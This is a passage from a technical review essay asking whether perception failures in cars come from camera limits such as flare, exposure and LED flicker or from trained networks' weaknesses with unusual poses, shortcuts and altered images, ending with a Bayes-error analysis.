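One form of flicker mitigation keeps the pixel exposed for at least one full LED cycle, so that every picture includes a pulse. But a 5-millisecond exposure lets in ten times as much light as a half-millisecond one, so the camera loses 20 decibels at the bright end of its range. Moving objects also blur more. HDR capture needs a very short exposure for the brightest things in the scene, which at night are often LED lamps. A split pixel can ease this conflict because its less sensitive part can stay exposed for the whole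 cycle without filling up. Onzon and colleagues cite a 2018 sensor that used this method to combine flicker mitigation with a range of 121 decibels.

### Why a better sensor does not remove flare

Flare forms before the light reaches the sensor. Every glass surface in the lens reflects a little light, which can bounce off other surfaces and land in the wrong part of the picture.

Flare from a very bright lamp can do harm even when it is a tiny fraction of the lamp's brightness. Suppose that flare equal to one ten-thousandth of that brightness falls on the part of the sensor that shows the door. In the example above, that is ten times as much light as comes from the door itself. If two neighbouring patches of the door have brightnesses of 1 and 0.5, flare turns them into 11 and 10.5, so a patch that was twice as bright as its neighbour is now less than 5% brighter. Even a perfect sensor would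 record 11 and 10.5. Software can subtract an estimate of the flare, but not the random noise that arrived with it.

Onzon and colleagues note that sensor noise tends to limit cameras with a low dynamic range, while stray light in the optics tends to limit HDR cameras. Beyond some point, then, a carmaker would gain more from better lens coatings, a lens hood or a cleaner windscreen than from a sensor with more range. Stray light is still a hardware fault, so it supports the camera explanation, but replacing the sensor alone would not be enough.

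### 202,000 photographs of a screen

The physics shows that a camera can fail to record an object, but not how often this causes a network's mistakes. The lit-screen experiment by Baek and colleagues gives some evidence. It produced ImageNet-ES, which has 202,000 photographs of 2,000 pictures covering 200 kinds of object, taken with the room's lamps on or off. For the 1,000 test pictures, the team used all 27 combinations of three ISO values, three shutter speeds and three apertures, and also took five shots with auto exposure.

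For eight of the eleven networks, auto exposure gave lower accuracy than the average of the 27 manual settings, even though some of those settings ruined the picture. ResNet-50, for example, averaged 50.2% across the manual settings but scored 32.2% with auto exposure. The best manual setting beat auto exposure for every network, by 9.9 to 47.9 percentage points. EfficientNet-B0, which has 5 million weights, identified 83.8% of the pictures with its best setting, while OpenCLIP-h, which is about 120 times larger, identified 79.1% with auto exposure.

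No single setting worked everywhere. Turning the room lights on or off while keeping the same manual setting changed accuracy by up to 18.2 points, so a camera would have to adjust to the scene. Feldman and colleagues filmed a flashing car at different shutter speeds and ISO values, and their tests also suggest that settings matter.

Baek and colleagues also improved the network by retraining ResNet-50 with photographs from their own collection in place of half its training pictures. Its accuracy on the test photographs rose from 49.6% to 55.8%. DeepAugment and AugMix, two popular methods that distort training pictures by computer, did not help on the real photographs. Adding them to simpler distortions lowered accuracy on those photographs from 50.4% to 49.1%, though it raised accuracy on digitally damaged pictures from 51.7% to 57.4%.

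Retraining added about 6 points, while switching from an average camera setting to the best one added about 30. The comparison is somewhat biased against retraining, because the team retrained on photographs of only 1,000 original pictures and used the correct answers to choose the best camera setting.

### Choosing a picture by the network's confidence

A camera on the road has no correct labels to check its shots against, so Lens, the system in the 2025 follow-up by Baek and colleagues, chooses the shot with the highest confidence. It requires no labelled data and leaves the network's weights unchanged.

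The researchers tested Lens on the photographs of the screen and on a new collection, ImageNet-ES Diverse, which contains 192,000 photographs of printed pictures under six kinds of lighting. The table gives the average accuracy of 12 networks.

| How the setting was chosen | Lit screen | Printed pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Auto exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| At random from the 27 manual settings | 65.6% | 21.4% |
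| One fixed setting, the best on average | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each picture, chosen with the answers | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Lens gained about 26 points over auto exposure on both collections. The gains ranged from about 9 points for DINOv2-g to 46.5 for ResNet-50, both on the lit screen. The researchers' headline gain of up to 47.58% is measured against random settings, for DINOv2-g on the printed pictures.

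On the printed pictures, Lens was only 1.5 points better than one well-chosen fixed setting. Most of its advantage there came from avoiding auto exposure, and very little from adapting to each scene.

Baek and colleagues also say that Lens can make up for a 50-fold difference in model size. They compared EfficientNet-B3, which has 12 million weights, with OpenCLIP-h, which has 632 million. The small network with Lens was more accurate than the large one with auto exposure, by 4.5 points on the lit screen and 10.2 points on the prints. The large network also benefited from Lens, and when both used it, the large one was ahead by 9.5 and 18.7 points.

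Lens also did better than three methods that use incoming unlabelled pictures to adjust a network as it runs. With auto exposure, the small network ResNet-18 identified 39.2% of the pictures on the lit screen. The adjustment methods lowered this to between 30.7% and 34.2%, while Lens raised it to 73.8%.

The speed claim needs qualification. All 27 shots take 2.41 seconds, during which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 67 metres. The fastest version of Lens takes 18 short-exposure shots in 0.16 seconds, or about 4 metres of travel. On the lit screen, this did not reduce the accuracy of the two small networks tested. On the printed pictures, which give off no light, EfficientNet-B0 fell from 39.6% to 31.4% and ResNet-18 from 34.6% to 25.1%. Both were still much more accurate than with auto exposure, but short exposures are least suitable for dark objects, such as the side of a police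 car at night.

For object detection, Baek and colleagues showed only selected examples, in which detectors found a dog in the pictures chosen by Lens and missed it in the auto-exposed ones. These examples suggest that the method might also help detectors, but they don't show how often it would.

### A re-test of Lens

In *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with a different camera. They printed 20 of the same source pictures, photographed the prints under five light levels, and varied the print size and lens zoom. They also photographed small models of a dog, a frog and two cars. The table gives averages for the same 12 networks.

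| What the camera photographed | Auto exposure | Lens | Best setting for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs of the 20 prints | 28.4% | 49.0% | 74.6% |
| New small prints, wide view | 53.9% | 52.3% | 79.2% |
| New small prints, zoomed in | 60.9% | 59.5% | 81.3% |
| New large prints, wide view | 86.3% | 85.1% | 94.7% |
| New large prints, zoomed in | 87.6% | 87.0% | 95.8% |
| Model dog, frog and cars | 62.5% | 51.4% | 97.9% |

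Lens lost its advantage in every new set-up. Yuan and colleagues noticed that the original auto-exposed photographs were unusually dark and blurred. The camera may have set its exposure for a large white page around a small picture, which would have left the picture too dark. They could not check this without the uncropped photographs. If they are right, Lens gained so much in the original test because auto exposure was measuring the wrong part of the scene. The new samples are small, especially the set of four models, but the result is consistent enough to cast doubt on the typical gain of 26 points.

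The last column still shows a large gap between auto exposure and the best possible setting, which Yuan and colleagues take as a sign that camera control could achieve more. The gap probably exaggerates what is possible, because a picture counts as correct in that column if the network names it properly in any one of the shots. There were 288 settings for the models, and a random one was right 41% of the time, so a score near 100% is not surprising and may include lucky guesses. The best settings in the 2024 experiment are better evidence because the researchers applied one setting to all the test pictures, so a network could not score well by getting each picture right in a different shot.

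The re-test also contains evidence for the camera explanation that is unrelated to exposure. With auto exposure, zooming in on the same small prints raised accuracy by 7 points without any change to the networks. Larger prints raised it by about 32 points in the wide view. Some of that gain reflects better printing, but much of it may come from having more pixels on the object, which a higher-resolution lens or sensor would also provide. For a police car 100 metres away, resolution could matter as much as exposure.

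### Exposure control trained for detection

In 2021, Onzon and colleagues went beyond still pictures to object detection from a moving car. They argued that an ordinary sensor with well-chosen exposures could be an alternative to an expensive HDR sensor.

Their system sets the exposure of each frame from the frame before it. A small network receives 59 histograms, which count the dark, medium and bright pixels in the whole picture and in parts of it. It also receives some of the detector's intermediate results, which indicate where objects may be. The network then outputs a number between 1/10 and 10 to multiply the exposure by. To keep the picture steady, the system applies only part of each correction, so even a tenfold correction changes the next frame's exposure by about 26%.

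Training such a system on the road would need a camera that could capture the same moment at different exposures. The researchers simulated this with 1,600 pairs of consecutive frames from an HDR camera. For each pair, they gave the first frame a wrong exposure and let the small network choose a correction. They then produced the second frame with the corrected exposure and ran the detector on it. They used the detector's errors to train the whole system, including the detector.

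They compared the result with a common method that keeps the picture's average brightness at half the maximum. The table gives mAP scores, which reward correct boxes and penalise false ones. The columns show how far the first frame's exposure was from normal.

| Exposure method and detector | 1.5 times | 4 times | 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average brightness, detector trained on ordinary pictures | 18.9 | 18.0 | 15.4 |
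| Average brightness, detector retrained on the new frames | 30.9 | 30.0 | 26.8 |
| Learned exposure, detector trained with it | 34.0 | 34.1 | 33.4 |

Learned exposure helped most when the first exposure was far from normal, as it might be at the end of a tunnel. The abstract's gain of "more than 6 points" matches that case, and the gain was about 3 points with the smallest exposure error. In a road test, the researchers mounted two cameras side by side in a car, drove the same route on two days and swapped the cameras' roles between days. Learned exposure scored 32.4, compared with 28.8 for the average-brightness method. They drove only in the daytime, so the test did not include flashing lamps in the dark.

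Retraining the detector added between 11 and 12 points in every column, considerably more than learned exposure added afterwards. Some of the last row's advantage may also come from training the detector and the exposure control together. The experiment supports better camera control, but the camera was a smaller problem in it than the detector's training.

Later work extends the idea to other parts of the camera. In 2024, Onzon and colleagues passed each exposure from an HDR sensor to the detection network separately, instead of merging the exposures into one picture. They trained the network to give more weight, at each place in the scene, to the exposure that showed it best. This raised mAP by 2.7 points over the usual merging and by 2.3 over merging by another network. The sensor had recorded the same light in each case, so the usual merging, which engineers design to please the human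 eye, must have been discarding useful information or making it harder to use.

Yan and colleagues used an optimisation program to choose a camera while training its exposure control and the detector. The program tried 350 designs in a driving simulator, varying the sensor, lens and mounting position. In ordinary conditions, the chosen camera was barely better than a standard one with learned exposure, scoring 0.325 against 0.318 on a scale from 0 to 1. With four times as much motion blur, the scores were 0.303 and 0.271. Tests on real driving pictures with artificial blur and noise showed a similar pattern. Better hardware therefore helped most in difficult conditions, as supporters of the camera explanation would expect.

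However, when the researchers kept the detector fixed and optimised only the camera and its exposure control, the score fell from 0.325 to 0.233. They had trained the detector on pictures from 350 random camera designs, but it could not adapt to the particular camera that the program chose. The loss was several times larger than any gain from the better camera in ordinary conditions.

*Neural Block-wise Auto-exposure for Single-Shot High Dynamic Range Imaging* (2026) sets a separate exposure time for each block of 16 by 16 pixels. A lamp and a door in different blocks could then each get a suitable exposure in the same shot, which would avoid the smearing that comes from merging successive shots. *ADEPT* (2026) adjusts exposure and gain while the camera moves, whereas Lens needs a scene that stays almost still while the camera takes its shots. ADEPT scores each picture by how well a network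 is likely to estimate distances from it, and uses recent scores to choose the next settings.

### Good pictures for people and good pictures for networks

The fixed detector's poor score and the experiments with still pictures raise the same objection. The shots that suited networks differed from those that suited people for printed pictures as well as for the lit screen. Under three of the six kinds of lighting, a version of ResNet-50 identified about 64% to 67% of the printed pictures from shots that looked too dark or too bright to a person. It identified 20% to 49% from auto-exposed shots and from shots with a setting that suited people.

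Baek and colleagues attribute this mismatch to training. The best picture for a network is the one with the most features it learned from its training data. The best setting for one network could also be a poor one for another network viewing the same scene. If lost detail were the only problem, a setting that preserved more detail should help every network and usually look better to people too. The glasses comparison is therefore misleading in one respect, because glasses restore a sharp image, while these settings work partly by making an unfamiliar image more familiar to the network.

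Im, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement Plasticity*, tested this idea more directly. Like Lens, their method takes 27 shots of a scene, but it chooses among them by their similarity to training pictures. It measures the mean μ and variance σ² of the network's internal values in its first three layers and compares them with the usual values for training pictures:

S = −(1/L) × Σ ( ‖μ − μ_train‖² + ‖σ² − σ²_train‖² )

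Here L is the number of layers, and a score closer to zero means a more familiar shot. The method keeps the five most familiar shots, makes cropped and flipped copies of them, and chooses the answer by a vote among the most confident predictions on those copies. It reached 87.9% on the lit screen and 67.3% on the printed pictures, compared with 84.9% and 65.2% for the best combinations of Lens with other methods.

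Voting accounts for much of the gain on the lit screen, because five randomly chosen shots still scored 86.5%. On the printed pictures, random shots scored only 61.9%, so choosing familiar ones added more than 5 points. Im and colleagues also found that the shots Lens chose were usually further from the training pictures when the answer was wrong than when it was right. A network can be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar picture, which is a weakness in any system that chooses its exposure by confidence.

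Supporters of camera control can accept all of this and still recommend it. If a network fails on a picture because the picture looks unlike the training data, an engineer can widen the training data or change the picture, and the cause matters less than which fix is easier. Lens needs no labelled pictures, whereas retraining needs them for each new condition and can make a detector worse, as it did with SSD in the tests with flashing lights. Lens also keeps working after the network is replaced, because it uses the confidence of whichever network is installed.

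The expense of a fix depends on what the engineer would have to change. A carmaker can send a retrained network or new exposure software to cars already on the road, but not a new lens or sensor. Carmakers already train their detectors, and in the 2021 driving experiment 1,600 labelled pairs of frames improved accuracy more than learned exposure did. The case for blaming the camera is strongest where it never recorded the light, since retraining cannot restore what is missing. The case is also good where an available setting would make a familiar object look familiar again. If a truck is lying on its side across the road, the right exposure can give a clear picture of its roof, but the network must still recognise the roof when it has only learned what the back of a truck looks like.

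## The case that the trained network is at fault

If a network mislabels a tipped-over school bus in a sharp, well-exposed daylight photograph, a better camera would not help. People who blame the network base their case on pictures like this, in which the image quality is good and only the scene is unusual. An object may lie at a strange angle, stand in an unexpected place or have a detail that such objects normally lack. The best-known experiments date from 2018 and 2019, and the strongest models have since lost some of the weaknesses those experiments revealed.

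### Vehicles at strange angles

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used computer graphics to rotate familiar objects. They bought detailed 3D models of 30 traffic objects, 20 of them vehicles, and rendered each against a plain background. They gave the images to Inception-v3, a network trained to recognize 1,000 classes on 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet.

In ordinary views, the network named 83% of the objects correctly, compared with 77% of ImageNet's real photographs, so the artificial look of the pictures was not a problem. When the objects were rotated and positioned at random, the network was right in only 3.09% of poses for the median object. Some of its wrong answers had very high confidence scores. In one pose, it labeled a fire truck a "fireboat" with a score of 0.98.

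The 3% figure overstates the network's weakness. Random poses include views from straight below and objects too distant to fill much of the picture, and most of the network's correct answers came from poses near the camera. People would fail on some of these pictures too. In a more informative second test, the researchers took 100 poses of each object that the network had got right and changed one angle or position at a time. The smallest forward or backward tilt that caused an error was typically about 8 degrees, which would hardly trouble a person.

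They also repeated the random poses under bright, medium and dim lighting. Accuracy for a typical object differed by at most 2.29 percentage points between settings, and they concluded that lighting could not explain the errors. The difference was bound to be small, because accuracy started at about 3% and could hardly fall. But if darkness had been the main problem, one might expect brighter light to raise accuracy substantially, and it did not.

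The object detector YOLOv3, which had learned from a different collection of photographs, also misclassified 75.5% of the poses that Inception-v3 got confidently wrong. YOLOv3 is one of the detectors that Feldman and colleagues later tested with flashing lights.

Retraining helped mainly with the objects used in it. The researchers added the odd poses to the training pictures of AlexNet, an older network, and its error rate on new poses of the same 30 objects fell from 99.67% to 6.7%. On seven other objects from the same classes, it fell only from 99.81% to 89.2%. The network had apparently learned how the 30 objects look from every side, but much less about how fire trucks in general look from below. Thirty objects are a very small sample to learn that from, so the result is weak evidence of what a carmaker's much larger collection could achieve.

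### Household objects in the wrong room

Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) collected 50,000 real photographs for *ObjectNet*, which addresses the possible objection that the earlier pictures were computer-made. They paid almost 6,000 people to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app randomly assigned each person a room, a way to turn the object and a camera position. The collection therefore contains many ordinary chairs lying on their sides and hammers in bathrooms.

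The researchers tested six networks released between 2012 and 2018 on the 113 kinds of object that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet. All six scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet pictures of the same kinds. ResNet-152, for example, named 29% of the ObjectNet objects correctly. In a preliminary test, seven people named about 95% correctly.

Phone cameras often take bad pictures in dim rooms, so poor image quality could have caused some of the drop. The app asked people to confirm that each photograph was not too blurry, and the team checked every picture by hand, but the checkers had instructions to be lenient. The human score is stronger evidence against this explanation, because people could name nearly everything in the photographs, so the pictures must have contained enough detail.

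Barbu and colleagues also compared photographs within the collection, all taken with the same kinds of phone. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst conditions was about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. When they kept only photographs taken in the better conditions, accuracy mostly returned to ImageNet levels. This appears to be strong evidence that the arrangement of the objects caused the drop.

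However, Barbu and colleagues ranked the conditions separately for each kind of object after seeing the scores, which lets chance inflate the gap between the best and worst conditions. There are about 160 photographs of each kind of object, or about 40 in each of the four rooms. Even if the room made no difference, the highest of the four rooms' scores would often exceed the lowest by around 10 points. The overall drop does not depend on this ranking, but the share they attribute to rooms and viewpoints does.

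Clutter may also explain part of the drop. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) and a longer follow-up, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), point out that ImageNet mostly teaches a network to name a single prominent object, whereas many ObjectNet photographs show a cluttered room. A network that answers "table" when shown a teapot on a table gets no credit. The follow-up recommends cutting out each object before testing. If clutter is responsible, the networks were less sensitive to rotation than they seemed, but there is no more reason to blame the camera.

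Extra training on ObjectNet itself helped less than usual. Training on eight photographs of each kind of object raised ResNet-152's accuracy from 29% to 39%, and 64 raised it to 50%. On 11 other collections, eight photographs typically added about 37 points. The researchers retrained only the network's last layer, so the network could use only the edges and patterns it had already learned to detect.

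### Shortcuts

Shortcut learning may explain both sets of failures. A network learns whatever cue predicts the labels in its training pictures, even if the cue has little to do with the object, and fails when the cue is missing or misleading. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues argued in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) that many of deep learning's apparently separate problems are symptoms of shortcut learning.

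Shortcuts follow from the way training works. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 990 of 1,000 training pictures of trucks show dark wheels above a strip of grey road, and that almost no other pictures do. A network that answers "truck" whenever it finds wheels above grey is right about 99% of the trucks. The other ten pictures add very little to the loss, so training does little to teach the network the shape of a truck. If the developers hold back some of the same collection for testing, about 99% of the test trucks will also have wheels above grey, so the network will score very well, and its weakness will show only when a truck is lying on its side.

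Backgrounds and textures are common shortcuts. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) summarises earlier findings that networks label the same object differently in different surroundings. Alcorn and colleagues used a plain background because networks can sometimes correctly name an object that has been removed from the picture. Shortcuts also affect more recent networks. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 models that match pictures with words and found that larger ones had almost no advantage on pictures with several misleading cues.

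The clearest sign of shortcuts for strange angles comes from *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024). Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues showed people and networks 3D models of 51 kinds of object and had them choose between two names for each picture. All five of the dedicated vision networks mistook a tipped stretcher for a matchstick, probably because its thin legs look like matches. People who saw the picture for only 40 milliseconds mostly chose correctly. They made other mistakes, such as confusing a jellyfish with a lampshade, which has a similar outline. The researchers concluded that the networks relied more on details and people more on overall structure, although they based this on a handful of examples.

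The five networks averaged 99.6% on upright objects and 67.1% on rotated ones, where guessing would score 50%. People with unlimited time scored 98.9% on the rotated objects. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the networks, because the researchers had picked almost half of the rotated pictures for having fooled another network. The five averaged 80% on the rest.

People lost much of their advantage when they saw the objects only briefly. Their accuracy on rotated objects was 88.4% after 150 milliseconds of viewing and 69.8% after 40 milliseconds. Drivers usually, but not always, have longer to look.

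The same study contains the first sign that the weakness was disappearing. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model that answers questions about pictures, scored 97.7% on the rotated objects, about as good as a person with unlimited time. GPT-4o scored 84.8% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 62.5%. All three used the same image files, so the differences in their scores must come from the models.

### A dog with five legs

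Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude are vision-language models, which take a picture and a question and write an answer. Many such models join an image encoder, which turns the picture into lists of numbers, to a language model trained on an enormous amount of text. They have therefore learned from text as well as from pictures that dogs have four legs.

Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Language Models are Biased*, tested whether this knowledge leads to wrong answers when a familiar thing has changed. They used image-editing software to add a leg to 91 animals and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo. They also altered flags, chessboards and other game boards, drew grids with one odd cell, and changed optical illusions so the well-known answer was wrong. Then they asked neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?"

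Five leading models of the time, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. They averaged 17.05% accuracy on the altered ones and 2.12% on the animals. About three quarters of all their answers would have been right for the familiar version. The illusion questions raise the 17% average, because the models got about half of them right, as they would have by guessing. Without those questions, the average is about 11%.

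Could the models simply have failed to detect the extra leg? Vo and colleagues checked this in several ways:

- They supplied each picture in three sizes, from 384 to 1,152 pixels along the longer side. Size made little difference. Enlarging a picture adds no real detail, but the result counts against the idea that the models needed more pixels.
- They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the numbers that the models' image encoders produce. It got 95.26% on the leg-counting pictures, so the information about the legs had survived the first stage of processing.
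- They removed the background, which raised average accuracy from 17.05% to 38.14%. The legs, stripes and squares were no clearer than before, but there was less around them to suggest the usual answer.
- They gave the test to people under time limits, who scored between about 45% and 96%. Some of the pictures were evidently hard to judge quickly, but even the lowest human score was well above the models' average.

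The probe is the strongest of these controls, though it has a limitation. The researchers trained it for this one task, so it could have picked up traces of information that the rest of the model never learned to use. But failing to use that information would also be a fault in the network.

Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026) found similar results in a larger test, *CounterCount*. They made 554 pairs of pictures, each with a normal and an altered version of the same thing, such as a rabbit with two ears and one with four. They tested 16 models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, and switched off the step-by-step reasoning that many models can do before answering. The models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the normal pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. People scored 98.9% and 97.5%, but each human answer was the majority vote of 25 people, which hides individual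 mistakes.

When the models were wrong about altered pictures, they gave the usual number 77% of the time. If they were just bad at counting, their wrong answers would have been more varied. They missed removals far more often than additions. For example, when an animal had a leg removed, they gave the usual number about two thirds of the time.

One experiment in *CounterCount* is direct evidence against the camera explanation. Blurring each altered picture except for the parts to be counted raised average accuracy by 4.3 points, presumably because the models were less likely to recognise the animal and assume it had the usual number of parts. Some of the gain may have come from the sharp patch showing the models where to look. Warning the models that the pictures might be altered also added 4.3 points, and letting four of the models reason before answering added 3.8.

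*Debias in Text, Believe Your Eyes* (2026) offers a different kind of evidence that the models had the right information. It tested three models by asking them the same questions about strange pictures several times. The chance of at least one correct answer was 15 to 22 percentage points higher with eight tries than with one. The paper concludes that knowledge from text suppresses the correct answer. This is weaker support than the probe, because more tries also make a lucky guess more likely.

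These models may do worst at counting. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), which covers several types of altered picture, reports the largest drop for counting.

### What has improved since

Vo and colleagues also found this weakness in GPT-5 and Grok-4, which came out in 2025, but it has since shrunk a great deal. By 21 October 2026, ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro had reached 83.6% on the same test, according to the model-ranking website AnotherWrapper (2026).

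| Test | Earlier result | Best later result | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated objects, choice of two names | 67.1% (five vision networks) | 97.7% (Gemini 1.5 Flash) | 98.9% |
| Altered familiar pictures | 17.05% (five models, 2025) | 83.6% (Seed 2.1 Pro, 2026) | about 45% to 96% |

By 2024, the best model could recognize rotated objects as well as people could, at least when it had only two names to choose from. On altered pictures, the best model is now within the human range. The test pictures did not change, so the improvement must have come from the models. This strengthens the case that the network was at fault for the earlier failures, but weakens any claim that networks cannot handle such pictures.

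The improvement is uneven. Of the 16 models tested in *CounterCount*, Gemma-4-31B, a Google model that anyone can download, scored highest on the altered pictures, with 64.6%. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the normal pictures, with 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones. Neither is among the strongest models of late 2026, and both might have done better with reasoning switched on.

Training aimed at the problem helps. *Seeing or Knowing?* (2026) presents a test of about 3,000 questions in which the picture contradicts common knowledge. Additional training made every model tested better at following the picture or general knowledge, whichever the question called for.

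The newest models still do worse on unusual puzzles. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results on 24 kinds of visual task, including jigsaws, paper folding and counting points, each with a standard and an out-of-distribution version. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 92.6% on the standard versions and 80.6% on the out-of-distribution ones, Gemini 4 Argon 87.6% and 73.0%, and Claude Opus 5.5 71.3% and 48.7%. None of these models had been trained on either version, so some of the gap may be because the unusual puzzles are harder.

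Progress in these large models does not automatically carry over to cars, whose detectors have to process images as fast as the camera captures them. The dedicated vision networks in the pose experiment are more like a car's detector than Gemini is, and they did badly.

### From clean pictures to a flashing lamp

A network's failure on a clean but odd picture proves that networks sometimes fail without any camera fault. But it doesn't prove that the network caused a particular failure on a picture that was also damaged, because the damage may have been the cause even if the network has weaknesses.

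The kind of oddity matters too. Turning a truck on its side changes the arrangement of its parts, whereas a flashing lamp changes colour and contrast but mostly not shape. A network might handle one change well and the other badly. Alcorn and colleagues tried three lighting levels, which could have helped connect the two kinds of change, but they used plain white light, and accuracy was too low for the comparison to reveal much.

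The experiments with altered pictures resemble the police car case even less, because the error is the opposite one. A vision-language model that gives a five-legged dog four legs has recognised the dog but missed its unusual feature, whereas a detector that loses a police car behind a flashing lamp has missed a familiar object because of something unusual. Both errors may come from relying on patterns in the training data, but fixing one would not necessarily fix the other. The five-legged dog is a better model for a different danger on the road, such as a system that recognises a parked truck but misses the ladder sticking out of the back.

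The closest evidence that the network was at fault for failures on flashing lights is still Feldman and colleagues' retraining of Faster R-CNN, which involved the relevant kind of unusual input and used the same recordings throughout.

Supporters of the camera explanation can accept everything in this section and still reply that it has little to do with driving. All drivers encounter darkness, glare and rain, while few ever see an overturned school bus. If most failures on the road happen in poor light, better cameras would prevent most of them, regardless of how networks handle unusual objects.

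This argument is reasonable but unproven. Testing it would require counting failures by lighting and comparing those counts with how much driving takes place in each kind of light. Even a clear excess of failures at night would not show the cause, because night pictures are harder to take and also often scarcer in training data. Alcorn and colleagues mention a similarly ambiguous case in their introduction, a fatal crash in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a white truck seen against a bright sky. They suggest that the view may have been unlike the training data, but a supporter of better cameras could equally blame the lack of contrast between the truck and the sky.

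Measuring the shares would take an experiment on real failures. A company could mount a much better camera beside the ordinary one in its test cars, as Onzon and colleagues did with two exposure methods, and collect a random sample of the moments when the system missed something. The sample should include misses that led to no crash, since crashes are rare and depend on luck. The company would then run the original network on the better camera's pictures, a better-trained network on the original pictures, and the better-trained network on the better pictures. It would also have to count false alarms. People checking for misses would need to look at both recordings, because the ordinary camera's video wouldn't show the objects it had failed to record.

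Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company collects 100 misses. Only the better camera would fix 30 of them, only the better network would fix 25, either one would fix 35, and the last 10 would need both. A camera maker could then truthfully claim that better cameras would prevent 65% of the failures, and a software company could just as truthfully claim that better training would prevent 60%. These figures add up to more than 100% because both include the 35 failures that either fix would prevent. For those 35, it makes little sense to ask which part was to blame, and the carmaker could choose the cheaper repair.

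## Whether the recorded image still contains the object

Retraining can help a network detect a police car only if the recorded image still contains some trace of the car. The camera explanation and the network explanation differ first on how often images contain such a trace. Experiments can in principle settle this, because a model's error rate can be divided into two parts.

### Two parts of an error rate

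Suppose a system must decide for each frame whether there is a car ahead. Let Y be the true answer, R the recorded signal, and g the method that turns the recording into an answer. Then

error of g = B(R) + excess

B(R) = 1 − average over recordings r of ( max over answers y of P(y | r) )

B(R) is the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible method, which gives the more probable answer for each recording. If 90% of the recordings that look exactly like this one come from roads with a car ahead, the best answer is "car", and it will be wrong 10% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of these unavoidable error rates over everything the camera records. Better capture can lower it by making recordings of occupied and empty roads less alike, but a better network cannot. The excess is the rest of the network's error, which a better network could remove.

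R can stand for one frame or for several seconds of video. The choice matters when a lamp flashes, because a frame taken at the peak of a flash may show nothing of the car, while one taken half a second later shows it clearly. The Bayes error can therefore be far lower for the clip than for its worst frames.

### Why later processing cannot bring the car back

The image signal processor turns the recording R into a finished picture Z, and the network receives only the picture. Because Z depends on the road only through R,

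I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; R)

Here I is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. This rule, the data processing inequality, means that processing a recording cannot add information about the scene. The Bayes error for the picture, B(Z), is therefore never lower than B(R).

Suppose tone mapping turns raw readings of 40 and 43 into the same picture value, 12. If that difference in brightness marked the edge of a door, the picture no longer shows the edge. Software can brighten or sharpen the patch, but it can't determine whether the original readings were 40 and 43 or both 40.

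Prior knowledge can still guide the interpretation. If 97 out of 100 blue lamps flashing at roof height over a road have a vehicle underneath, a network that has learned this can answer "vehicle" when the image shows only the lamp, and it will usually be right. The Bayes error already allows for such knowledge, since the best possible method takes into account how often each thing occurs. But this knowledge cannot identify the three lamps with no vehicle underneath. A flare remover that paints in a plausible car door has the same limitation.

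The inequality describes what an ideal method could extract, and real networks extract less. Processing can therefore help a real network by putting the information in a form the network has learned to use, as the flare remover did for the retrained YOLOv3. The excess error then falls, while the Bayes error stays the same or rises slightly.

With the processor included, the error has three sources:

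error = B(R) + [ B(Z) − B(R) ] + [ error − B(Z) ]

The first term is the loss at the lens and sensor, the second is the loss in the image processor, and the third is the loss in the network. A new sensor addresses the first term, but a carmaker might remove the second with a software update.

### An example with 1,000 frames

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher collects 1,000 night frames, half with a police car behind a flashing lamp and half with no car. The original model, a model retrained without these frames, and a group of people looking at the same image files each classify every frame as "car" or "no car".

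| Who judged the frames | Right | Wrong | Bayes error is at most | Original model's excess is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 700 | 300 | 30% | 0 points |
| Retrained model | 850 | 150 | 15% | 15 points |
| Human observers | 900 | 100 | 10% | 20 points |

The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible method, so it can't be higher than any actual judge's error rate. People were wrong 10% of the time and the original model 30%, so a better network could have avoided at least 20 of the model's 30 points of error. With 1,000 frames, chance could shift the 10% by about 2 points either way.

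The ceiling does not fall to 6% even if either the people or the retrained model got each of 940 frames right. Choosing the right judge for each frame requires knowing the answer, and guessing alone can produce a high combined score. If two people each tossed a coin for every frame, at least one of them would be right on about 750 of the 1,000 frames.

None of these scores can show that information is missing, because a better judge might still score higher. Setting a lower bound on the Bayes error requires a different kind of evidence. Suppose the researcher finds 30 pairs of frames that are identical pixel for pixel, one taken with a car in the scene and one without. Any method must give both frames in a pair the same answer, so it gets one frame in each pair wrong and makes at least 30 mistakes, or 3%. The Bayes error is then between 3% and 10%, and the original model's excess error is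 between 20 and 27 points.

Even so, a better camera could fix more than 10 points, because a new picture can also reduce the excess by looking more like the training data, as the experiments with camera settings showed.

### People and networks on the same damaged pictures

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compared how well people and networks recognised pictures damaged in twelve ways, including blur, low contrast and added noise. People saw each picture for 200 milliseconds and clicked on one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or bottle. Three networks trained on ordinary photographs chose from the same categories.

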